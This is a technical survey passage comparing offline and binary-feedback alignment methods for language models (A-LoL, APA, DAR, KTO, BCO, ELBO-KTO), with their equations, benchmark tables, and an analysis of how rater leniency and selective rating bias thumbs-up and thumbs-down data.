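Researchers adapted these ideas to language models in several ways. The two methods from 2023, A-LoL and advantage-induced policy alignment, used models that are now small and dated. Their scores are therefore of historical interest, but the comparisons between methods are still informative.

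Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, proposed A-LoL, short for Advantage-Leftover Lunch. It treats the whole response as one action with one reward. The reference policy writes responses to a separate set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and a small value network on top of the frozen reference policy learns to predict the scores. Training then discards every logged response whose reward falls below the prediction. For the others, the update is

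(r − V(x)) × (π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) × ∇log π(y|x).

The ratio in the middle is an importance weight, which corrects for training one policy on another's responses. Baheti and colleagues clip it to keep it close to 1. They treat the logged responses as if πref had generated them, because πref had already learned to imitate those responses. The value network trains on separate prompts, so it can't memorise the ratings in the log, which avoids one of DRO's weaknesses.

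The main test used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 143,000 training pairs. The win rates compare the model's responses with the ones people preferred in the test data.

| Method | Reward-model score | Average length | Helpfulness wins, GPT-4 judge | Helpfulness wins, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred responses | 51.9 | 43 | – | – |
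| A-LoL with reward in place of advantage | 55.1 | 39 | – | – |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL with a weight per token | 57.6 | 40 | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 | 41.2% | 47.8% |
| PPO | 48.0 | 17 | – | – |

DPO had the highest reward-model score and much longer responses, but both judges preferred A-LoL. The human comparisons covered fewer than 140 prompts per method, so a gap of about six points could easily be due to chance. The increase from 51.9 to 57.3 is clearer evidence that weighting and filtering improve on plain imitation.

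However, this experiment didn't test unpaired data. A-LoL used only the preferred response from each pair and then discarded about a third of those responses. The pairwise comparisons had already removed most of the bad responses before A-LoL was applied.

In a second experiment, Baheti and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model on single Reddit replies, using 88,000 upvoted replies in one run and 87,000 downvoted replies in another. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. A-LoL raised the reward from 2.93 to 3.15 out of 5 with the upvoted replies, and from 2.87 to 3.14 with the downvoted ones. It thus found useful examples even in poor data, but only because the reward was a graded score independent of the votes. If the votes had been the ratings, A-LoL would have discarded every downvoted reply.

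### Advantage-induced policy alignment: a squared loss without the normaliser

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, replace the weighted imitation with a squared error:

(log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x) − A(x, y)/τ)².

A is the advantage over the average reward of the previous round's policy. Up to a constant factor, this loss is the DRO loss with the average reward in place of the soft value. The method, called APA, applies the loss to each token separately and generates new responses throughout training.

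The exact target would also contain log Z, which APA sets to zero because Z, the average of exp(A/τ), is close to 1 + E[A]/τ when A/τ is small, and advantages average about zero. In the running example, the approximation is good at τ = 1, where Z is 1.02 on the easy prompt and 1.03 on the hard one, but at τ = 0.1, Z on the hard prompt is 669. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, but a single token usually changes the expected reward far less than a whole response does, so their advantages may have been small enough for the approximation to hold. They add that their policies moved too slowly for Z to matter much.

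"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment" compared APA with PPO and AWR on StackExchange questions, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and on conversations, using Pythia models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. APA reached a higher reward than the other two methods on both datasets, with similar or smaller divergence from the starting model. AWR was unstable on StackExchange at every setting tested. When AWR trains in rounds, each new policy is a reweighted copy of the previous one, and nothing keeps it close to the original model.

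With a fixed dataset, however, APA's performance could drop significantly. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues attribute this to responses that the data doesn't cover. A wrong baseline may also have contributed, as it can in DRO. APA's better results came from online training, so they give little support for using the squared loss on logged ratings.

### Direct Advantage Regression: a second anchor

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, deal with the drift by penalising divergence from two policies, the original reference policy with strength α and the current sampling policy π_t with strength β. The optimal policy is proportional to

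πref^(α/(α+β)) × π_t^(β/(α+β)) × exp(A/(α+β)),

and projecting it as in AWR gives each response the weight

(πref/π_t)^(α/(α+β)) × exp(A/(α+β)).

The first factor is a softened version of the correction that restores the pull towards πref. It becomes the full ratio when β = 0. In most of the tests, α was a tenth of α + β, which reduces a ratio of 17,000 to about 2.7.

The method, DAR for short, samples several responses to each prompt in every round, has another language model score each one, and subtracts the group's average score. He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with scores from a 72-billion-parameter model. GPT-4-Turbo compared the results with the starting model:

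| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed human preferences | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on new AI preferences | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO on AI scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, on AI scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several responses | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

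DAR scores highest on every task, but fine-tuning on the best response comes within five points on each and within 0.2 on summaries. The small gap is less surprising given DAR's settings. He and colleagues scale the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and cap the weights at 20, and a total penalty of 0.05 worked best in their helpfulness tests. Ignoring the correction for the reference policy, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the maximum weight of 20, while one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. DAR at these settings therefore nearly amounts to fine-tuning on above-average responses.

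In a second experiment, which used a reward model trained on human preferences, the gap was even smaller. DAR scored 8.526 on MT-Bench (the paper's text has 8.572), compared with 8.502 for RLOO and 8.400 for the starting model.

DAR also worked almost as well with one response per prompt as with several. With one response there is no group average to subtract, so the method weights by reward instead, which by the cancellation proof shouldn't change the optimum. But DAR sampled each response from the current policy, and unweighted imitation of a policy's own samples leaves it unchanged on average, so only the differences in weight have any effect. The one-response result can't be carried over to training on an old log, where even unweighted imitation pulls the model towards the logged responses.

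### What is left with one binary rating per prompt

| Method | What it becomes with one rating of 1 or 0 per prompt | What a log may lack |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | Imitation of every response, with more weight on a thumbs-up | Nothing |
| A-LoL | Imitation of thumbs-up responses only, with weight 1 − V(x) | Ratings of the reference policy's own responses |
| APA | DRO with the average reward as the baseline | New responses and a way to score them |
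| DAR | AWR with a correction towards the reference policy | The original probability of each response, and new scored responses |

A-LoL changes the most, because a thumbs-down always falls below a baseline between 0 and 1, so the filter removes all the negative feedback. The baseline then affects only the weight of each thumbs-up, which is about 0.05 on the easy prompt and 0.95 on the hard one. Favouring rare successes is sensible if the ratings are accurate. But if raters mislabel 5% of responses, A-LoL would give the most weight to the least reliable thumbs-ups, since half of those on the hard prompt would belong to bad answers, compared with 0.3% on the easy prompt.

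### Does pushing bad responses down help?

AWR can lower the probability of a bad response only indirectly, by raising the probability of other responses, whereas DRO lowers it directly and stops once it reaches its target.

Du and colleagues argue against such suppression. If a response has a fixed negative weight, the loss keeps falling as the response's probability approaches zero, so training has no natural end and can become unstable. This argument is sound for plain policy-gradient training on a fixed log, which could push down the same thumbs-down response in every pass through the data. Du and colleagues direct it at DPO and A-LoL, but it fits neither well, because DPO's loss can't go below zero and A-LoL discards negative advantages. Nor does it apply to DRO, whose squared loss has a minimum.

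The strongest evidence for lowering the probability of bad responses comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared training only on a model's correct answers, to raise their probability, with training only on its wrong answers, to lower theirs. On Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers alone reached 94.0% accuracy on the MATH test set, about the same as GRPO, which uses both kinds of answer and reached 93.9%. Training on correct answers alone didn't improve that model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised first-attempt accuracy but made answers less varied. With more than eight attempts per problem, the model was less likely to find a correct answer than before training.

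Their analysis of the gradient explains how a model can improve without seeing a correct answer. Lowering one token's probability raises the others in proportion to how likely they already are, so the freed probability goes to the model's next-best guesses. This helps only if those guesses are good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on logic puzzles, where the models were initially weak, and training on correct answers alone did better.

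*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes more broadly that ruling out errors is inherently more efficient than specifying good answers because errors, unlike good answers, can be listed. This seems doubtful for conversation, where there are countless ways to write a bad reply and a thumbs-down rules out only one of them. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) finds that models learn much more from plausible wrong answers than from obviously wrong ones. A thumbs-down on a recent model's best attempt is therefore probably more useful than one on an old model's clumsy reply.

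Zhu, Xia and colleagues also trained on fresh responses, which makes suppression safer. Once a wrong answer becomes rare, the model stops producing it and training stops penalising it. Training on a log can keep penalising the answer after it becomes rare, so the objective must limit the suppression, as DRO's target does. *NFT* (2025) uses a different limit. It treats the original model as a mixture of a policy that gives only correct answers and one that gives only wrong answers, and fits the wrong-answer policy to the observed mistakes by ordinary imitation. Since the mixture is fixed, this also determines the correct-answer policy. But the mixing proportion is the model's success rate on the prompt, which a log with one binary rating per prompt can't supply.

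The mathematics experiments described in the section on DRO are the closest test on fixed data with right-or-wrong labels. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone did worse than DRO on Gemma and Qwen2 but better on the long-reasoning model. This reversal could be because a long wrong solution may contain many correct steps, and penalising the whole response lowers their probability too. These runs had 20 solutions per problem, so the data gave DRO a good estimate of how hard each problem was. One rating per prompt would provide much less information. A developer who can't estimate the baseline well has good reason to start by fine-tuning on the thumbs-up responses, and to add suppression of the thumbs-down responses only if it improves results on held-out prompts.

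## Binary labels with a shared threshold: KTO and BCO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) train on both thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, without a value network or newly scored responses. Fine-tuning on thumbs-up responses alone discards the thumbs-down ones. Each method compares a response's log-ratio with a threshold shared by all prompts in a batch.

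### The KTO loss

KTO uses ideas from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in experiments with money.

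Ethayarajh and colleagues turn this into a loss for one rated response in four steps:

1. Calculate the log-ratio, which takes the place of the amount of money.
2. Subtract the reference point z₀ to get the margin. For a thumbs-down, reverse its sign.
3. Multiply by τ and apply the logistic function σ. The result is a value between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract that value from 1 and multiply by a weight, λ_D for desirable responses or λ_U for undesirable ones.

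Written out, the loss is

thumbs-up: λ_D [1 − σ(τ(log-ratio − z₀))]

thumbs-down: λ_U [1 − σ(τ(z₀ − log-ratio))].

Kahneman and Tversky's formula raises gains and losses to the power 0.88, which makes training numerically unstable. The logistic function keeps the S shape, steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides. A larger τ makes the curve flatten sooner, which in practice keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

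KTO, though named after Kahneman and Tversky, departs from their prospect theory in how it weights gains and losses. Its weights for desirable and undesirable responses are both 1 by default, so losses count no more than gains. KTO also assigns the weight by the response's label, whereas prospect theory applies loss aversion to any outcome below the reference point.

### Estimating the reference point

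KTO defines z₀ as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The idea is that raising the log-ratios of all responses also raises z₀, so the policy gains nothing. To make progress, it has to learn what distinguishes the good responses.

Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so KTO uses the responses already in the batch. It pairs the first prompt with the second response, the second with the third, and so on, and the last prompt with the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If three pairs have log-ratios of 2, 5 and −1, z₀ is 2 for all three examples. The correctly matched pairs would give a poor estimate, because people often picked those responses as especially good or bad and their log-ratios are unusually large.

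If the average is negative, KTO sets z₀ to zero. A true KL divergence is never negative, but this estimate can be, because the responses don't come from the policy and don't answer the prompts they're paired with. Setting negative values to zero makes the estimate less noisy but biases it upward.

KTO also treats z₀ as a constant when it calculates gradients, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say is for stability. If gradients passed through z₀, the policy could reduce its loss on a thumbs-up by making an unrelated response to the same prompt less likely, which would teach it nothing about quality. Because z₀ is held constant, it affects only the size of an update. A thumbs-up always raises the response's probability and a thumbs-down always lowers it, whatever the value of z₀.

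### Why extreme examples stop counting

Differentiating the loss gives each response's log-probability a push of size

λ τ σ(τ × margin) (1 − σ(τ × margin)),

upwards for a thumbs-up and downwards for a thumbs-down. The product of the two σ terms is 0.25 at the threshold and approaches zero on both sides. The table shows it at τ = 0.1, next to the corresponding factor for a thumbs-up in BCO, which uses a different curve.

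| Log-ratio minus threshold | KTO | BCO, thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| −30 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| +30 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| +50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

KTO and BCO both update very little on a thumbs-up response that is already far above the threshold. They differ when a thumbs-up response is far below it, meaning that the policy now assigns the response a very low probability. KTO again updates very little, while BCO makes almost its largest possible update.

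Ignoring the response is useful if its label is wrong. When a user clicks thumbs-up on a bad answer, other ratings may teach the policy to avoid such answers, and the mistaken thumbs-up then has little effect on training. But the loss treats a correct label on an unusual answer the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower τ and more passes through the data. At τ = 0.01, a response 50 below the threshold still gets 94% of the maximum gradient weight.

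The filter also cannot reduce the weight of wrong labels at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero. They keep full weight until the policy has learned enough to contradict them. Length affects the filter too, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. An average change of 0.1 per token gives a 500-token response a log-ratio of 50 but a 50-token response only 5, so long responses lose weight sooner.

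### Class weights

Logs rarely contain equal numbers of good and bad ratings. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5.

For a log with one good example for every ten bad ones, the recommended λ_D is between 10 and 15 when λ_U = 1. At 10, the two classes have the same total weight, and at 15 the good examples have 1.5 times as much. The range is based on experiments in which the best ratio of good to bad total weight was 4:3 on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback. For tasks such as avoiding toxic text, the KTO paper suggests that a ratio below 1 may work better. The general recommendation gives gains at least as much total weight as losses, whereas loss aversion would give losses more.

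The weights do more than balance the classes. Suppose that a share q of users would give a response a thumbs-up. Averaged over users, the push on that response is proportional to λ_D q − λ_U (1 − q), which is positive only if

q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

With equal weights, KTO makes responses more likely if more than half of users like them and less likely otherwise. With a weight of 10 on good ratings and 1 on bad ones, the cutoff drops to 1/11, or 9.1%, which is also the share of good ratings in the log. The class weights therefore act as a constant baseline on the rating, and balancing the classes sets that baseline to the average rating.

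### Ablations

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback, changing one part of KTO at a time. The table gives scores on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| One response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
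| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Cross-entropy curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by about four points on each test. Raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33, well inside the recommended range, had a larger effect in the same experiment, lowering BBH from 52.6 to 45.4. The results have no error bars, so part of either difference could be noise.

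The shape of the value function matters more. If it is linear, the push on each response never fades, so nothing limits the suppression of disliked responses. The model's BBH score fell to 6.1. Oddly, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 57.2 to 57.3, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.4% to 10.3%.

### BCO: a classifier whose loss bounds DPO's

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from classification instead of psychology. Let a be τ times the log-ratio. BCO treats a − δ as a classifier's score for "this response is good", where δ is a shared threshold, and trains with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

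thumbs-up: −log σ(a − δ)

thumbs-down: −log σ(δ − a).

To connect this with DPO, take a good response with score a⁺ and a bad one with score a⁻, both for the same prompt. Adding their two losses and multiplying out gives

log(1 + exp(a⁻ − a⁺) + exp(δ − a⁺) + exp(a⁻ − δ)).

The DPO loss for the same pair is log(1 + exp(a⁻ − a⁺)). The BCO loss has two additional positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is always larger than the DPO loss, and minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The sum of the additional terms is smallest when δ is halfway between a⁺ and a⁻.

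Suppose training has lowered both scores, to −1 for the good response and −3 for the bad one. The DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO loss is 1.36 with δ = 0 and 0.63 with δ = −2, which is a much tighter bound on the DPO loss. The shift also changes each label's weight in the gradient. At δ = 0, the thumbs-up has 15 times the weight of the thumbs-down, and this imbalance pulls the policy back towards the reference model. At δ = −2, the weights are equal.

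In practice, BCO sets δ halfway between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and smooths it over batches. The proof picks a different δ for each pair, so using a single shared value loosens the bound on prompts with unusual scores. More seriously, a log with one response per prompt contains no pairs, so there is no DPO loss to bound. The theorem explains why BCO should behave like DPO on data that began as pairs, but, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, minimising an upper bound on the DPO loss does not necessarily minimise the loss itself.

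The BCO paper criticizes KTO for clamping its threshold, z₀, at zero. On responses typical of the reference model, the average log-ratio becomes negative as soon as the policy moves, so the threshold should be able to go below zero too. In the paper's training run of Llama-3.1-8B on the Capybara dataset, z₀ fell to zero early and stayed there. With the threshold at zero, KTO pushes a thumbs-up response scoring −1 about four times as hard as a thumbs-down response scoring −3, so it has a milder form of the same problem.

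Differences in the earlier fine-tuning data may explain why z₀ collapsed here but mattered in the Zephyr ablation. Jung and colleagues had first fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses from the same dataset, and Ethayarajh and colleagues predict that z₀ will quickly approach zero in that case. Zephyr-SFT had been fine-tuned on a different dataset.

As judged by GPT-4o, BCO performed about as well as DPO on UltraFeedback and Capybara with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, while cross-entropy with δ = 0 did worse. BCO's responses were the longest. On Capybara, Llama-3.2-3B's responses averaged 417 tokens with BCO, 387 with DPO and 323 with KTO, so length may explain some of BCO's advantage over KTO.

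For HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness scores and mostly real users' prompts, they labelled the top score of 4 as a thumbs-up and everything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models. They then trained two instruction-tuned models on the same data and ran standard chat benchmarks:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
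|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 8.19 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 8.48 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scores highest on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard for both models, but by small margins. Arena-Hard's confidence intervals extend about two points either way. On AlpacaEval 2, BCO left the Qwen model slightly below its starting point.

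The comparison with KTO is less convincing, because the settings put KTO at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs two to ten times DPO's learning rate and recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of this size. Jung and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less for every method. A low learning rate would by itself keep KTO close to the reference model, an effect they attribute to the clamp. On HelpSteer2, where 39% of labels were thumbs-ups, they also report setting λ_U, the weight on thumbs-downs, to 1.58, but balancing the classes requires that value for λ_D, the weight on thumbs-ups. If the code matches the text, thumbs-downs had 2.5 times the total weight of thumbs-ups, far outside the recommended range.

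The two papers' results also conflict on the curve. BCO uses cross-entropy, which did badly in the KTO ablation, where it also cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 7.4%. That ablation kept KTO's reference point, so BCO's better threshold may explain the difference, but neither paper tests KTO's curve with BCO's threshold.

### KTO for diffusion language models

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that combination. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. Calculating the exact probability of a response is impractical, so the paper's method, ELBO-KTO, replaces each log-probability with an estimate of a lower bound, made by masking random tokens and checking how well the model predicts them. ELBO-KTO keeps KTO's curve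 but sets the threshold to the average estimated log-ratio of the batch's own responses, with no mismatched pairs and no clamp. If a batch has as many good labels as bad ones, this threshold equals BCO's δ before smoothing.

LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, was trained separately on kto-mix-14k and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 65.9% of the time for kto-mix-14k and 62.3% for UltraFeedback, counting each tie as half a win. A second judge preferred them 63.8% and 62.2% of the time. Training on UltraFeedback also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.5% to 82.8%.

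The threshold made a larger difference here than in the Zephyr ablation. In three pairs of runs, adding it raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points. Jindal and colleagues also prove that the batch average adds the least noise of any threshold shared across the batch, but the proof doesn't cover thresholds that vary by prompt.

### Does the shared threshold make KTO suboptimal?

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch, and that this biases it towards policies that are suboptimal under the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply, in effect, that KTO maximises a different objective, the utility that people get from the model's responses.

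This criticism is wrong about KTO as defined. At the optimal policy, τ times the log-ratio is r − V*(x), where V*(x) is the soft value. The exact z₀ for a prompt is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, so it contains the same V*(x). Subtracting it cancels the soft value, as comparing two paired responses does, and leaves the reward minus the policy's average reward. Only the batch estimate of z₀ is shared across prompts, and even that may do little harm. In the running example at τ = 1, the exact z₀ is 0.013 on the easy prompt and 0.043 on the hard one, a difference of 0.03, while the soft values differ by 0.89.

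The criticism is right about the outcome, but the cause is that KTO has no finite target. If the ratings have no noise, its loss is lowest when every response is good on both the easy and the hard prompt, whereas the standard objective's optimum has 98.1% good responses on the easy prompt and 12.5% on the hard one. The policy stops short of KTO's optimum only because the gradient shrinks and training ends. The same would happen with a single prompt, where a shared partition function requires no assumption. Whether this is a defect depends on how far one trusts the ratings, since few developers want 12.5% good answers for their own sake.

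The class weights are a more practical concern. Suppose that users approve of 80% of responses to one prompt and 20% of responses to another, but the responses to each prompt are all equally good, so there is nothing to learn. KTO with equal weights still pushes up logged responses to the first prompt and pushes down those to the second. On an old log these pushes do not cancel, which is the same error that a constant baseline causes. The error is more explicit in BCO. With equal numbers of each label, BCO's loss is lowest when τ times the log-ratio equals log(q/(1 − q)) + δ, which is the equation behind DRO with the log-odds of approval as the reward and −δ as the soft value of every prompt.

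Richemond and colleagues' experiments don't measure this cost, since their test of a single value concerns DRO, and DRO-V had richer labels than KTO.

A theorem supports the utility claim. Adding the same amount h(x) to all rewards for a prompt leaves preferences and the optimal policy unchanged but changes the values that KTO's curve assigns, so preferences do not determine utility. The theorem holds the reference point fixed while the rewards shift. If the reference point is the reward a person expects, as in Ethayarajh and colleagues' general definition, it also rises by h(x) and the values stay the same. The theorem gives no reason to think that KTO's policy is better, because the optimal policy is unchanged in either case.

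There is also little evidence that the curve describes how people value text. It comes from choices about money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the true function for text is almost certainly different. Their claim establishes that failing to maximise the standard objective isn't automatically a mistake, but it doesn't establish that KTO maximises anyone's utility.

The datasets in these papers don't settle how much a shared baseline hurts in practice. When a pair becomes two labels, each prompt gets one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, so easy and hard prompts have the same approval rate and a shared baseline does no harm. Keeping only one response from each pair doesn't change this, because the label still records which of two answers was better. HelpSteer2 comes closer to absolute ratings, but Jung and colleagues dropped prompts whose two responses had equal scores. About 77% of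 the remaining prompts have exactly one thumbs-up, and the rest have none. A shared baseline would do the most harm on a log of user reactions, where approval can vary far more from prompt to prompt.

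## What thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure

A thumbs-down can come from a hard prompt or a strict rater as well as a bad response, and most users leave no rating. Every objective described so far still uses the rating as a measure of response quality. Paired comparisons address some of these problems, more than a value baseline does.

### A lenient rater and a strict rater

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have true qualities of 6 and 5 out of 10. A strict rater scores every response two points too low, and a lenient rater two points too high. Each rater clicks thumbs-up on any response they score at 6 or higher.

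| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Better response (quality 6) | 4, thumbs-down | 8, thumbs-up |
| Worse response (quality 5) | 3, thumbs-down | 7, thumbs-up |

Suppose a strict rater scores the better of two responses 4 and the worse one 3, while a lenient rater scores them 8 and 7. Both raters put the better response one point ahead. If the log contains only the strict rater's 4 for the better response and the lenient rater's 7 for the worse one, their average of 5.5 as the value baseline gives the better response an advantage of −1.5 and the worse one +1.5. Training then shifts the policy toward the worse response.

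The baseline removes the effect of prompt difficulty and any leniency shared by everyone who sends the prompt. It can't correct for differences between raters on the same prompt, because it is a single number for that prompt.

If responses are assigned to raters at random, differences in leniency only add noise, and averaging enough ratings recovers the true order. With strict and lenient raters equally common, each response needs 32 ratings before the standard error of the difference falls to half the true gap, whereas one direct comparison would have been enough to order the two responses. Assignment isn't always random, though. If a company gives its newest model to paying customers first, and they are more lenient, that model's responses will look better than they are no matter how many ratings the company collects.

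Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lose more information than scores do. In the example, the strict rater gives both responses a thumbs-down and the lenient rater gives both a thumbs-up, so even comparing two ratings from the same person shows no difference in quality.

It is hard to say how large leniency is in practice. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), four crowd workers scored each of 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. The fourth worker's score differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average, but this figure includes every kind of disagreement between raters, not just leniency.

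### Who leaves a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often 372 Google developers rated an internal coding assistant. In nine weeks, the developers left about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or about one for every two developers. They were on 0.6% of the 36,000 turns and in 2% of conversations. Subtracting each person's average rating could in principle correct for leniency, but most of these developers left too few ratings for a meaningful average.

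Meta's 0.1% rate of heart reactions was even lower. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites 1–3% from *DRIFT* (2025), but that is a share of users rather than messages.

Low rating rates matter more because the users who rate aren't a random sample. Suppose a plain answer satisfies 80% of users, 0.5% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 users, 40 click thumbs-up and 40 click thumbs-down, so the approval rate is only 50%. If these click rates were the same for every response, approval rates would still rank responses by how many users they satisfy. But another answer might satisfy only 70% of users and have a warm ending that leads 2% of the satisfied users to click thumbs-up. With the same thumbs-down rate as before, it gets 140 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs, so its approval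 rate is 70% and it looks better than the plain answer.

The direction of the bias depends on how people give feedback. Nam and colleagues also classified the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often just leave. Meta's hearts are biased towards positive feedback, since a heart can only be positive. Han and colleagues found them clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where users bond with the AI. Their training data labels every message without a heart as 0, which treats a missing heart as disapproval. Users also rarely heart refusals, and the resulting reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals.

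| Source of variation | Comparison by one rater on one prompt | Value baseline for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | Stays, as intended | Stays, as intended |
| Prompt difficulty | Cancels | Cancels if the baseline is accurate |
| Rater leniency | Cancels | Only the average for the prompt cancels |
| Who chooses to rate | Stays | Stays |

Selection stays in the second column because users can ignore a request to compare two answers, just as they can ignore a thumbs button. Paying people to judge every example avoids this, but the judgments then come from paid raters instead of users.

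Ratings still carry some information. Han and colleagues found that people who gave a larger share of hearts or thumbs-ups on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and people who gave more thumbs-downs were less likely to be. The association held after the researchers controlled for first-day activity.

### Signals from people who don't rate

Chatbot users leave some trace of their reaction even when they don't rate a response, so implicit signals could reduce the selection problem. Nam and colleagues' sentiment classifier found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, over 13 times the rate of explicit ratings, and it matched human labels in 75% of the cases they checked. However, a correct answer can still annoy a developer, and frustration may partly reflect how hard the task was, since negative conversations lasted about ten turns and neutral ones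 four.

Two other projects try to separate the user's reaction from the quality of the answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a language model label each user reply to a coding assistant twice, once for the user's verdict and once for whether that verdict was fair. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines whether refusals or badly written prompts could explain negative user replies in public chat logs, and describes the feedback as a noisy training signal.

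Chang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred from how they read them. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers, and used webcams to estimate where they looked, while the workers questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. In 695 tasks, the workers compared two responses side by side. The classifier's inputs included reading time and how far the worker had read.

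Reward models given only the text were correct about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The classifier with mouse and gaze data reached 64%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because Chang and colleagues picked its 50 features using all the data, including the test examples. Without that step, accuracy was 61%.

They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the responses out of 10:

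| Source of the preferences | Average gain over fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Predictions from mouse only | 0.35 |

Oddly, predictions of the workers' preferences worked better than the preferences themselves. Chang and colleagues point out that the predictions come with a confidence level, which their version of DPO uses to emphasise clear cases. That can't fully explain the result, because the text predictions had confidence levels too. It is also unclear why adding gaze data made the classifier more accurate but the trained models worse. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the advantage of mouse data is probably not due to chance, but it needs replication.

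There is less evidence for single responses. In a separate set of 248 examples, workers saw one response at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. The classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 52% for text alone, though the text result has a standard error of nearly seven points. The two responses answered different questions, so differences between the prompts can affect the comparison. Implicit signals also have nuisance factors. Mouse position mostly follows reading when a response is long enough to scroll, and workers read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one.

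### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

A comparison and a pair of ratings can also disagree because people judge differently when they see two responses together. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. Thirteen workers scored the responses one at a time, and 13 others chose the better response in each pair or called a tie. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the choice on 59.4% of pairs.

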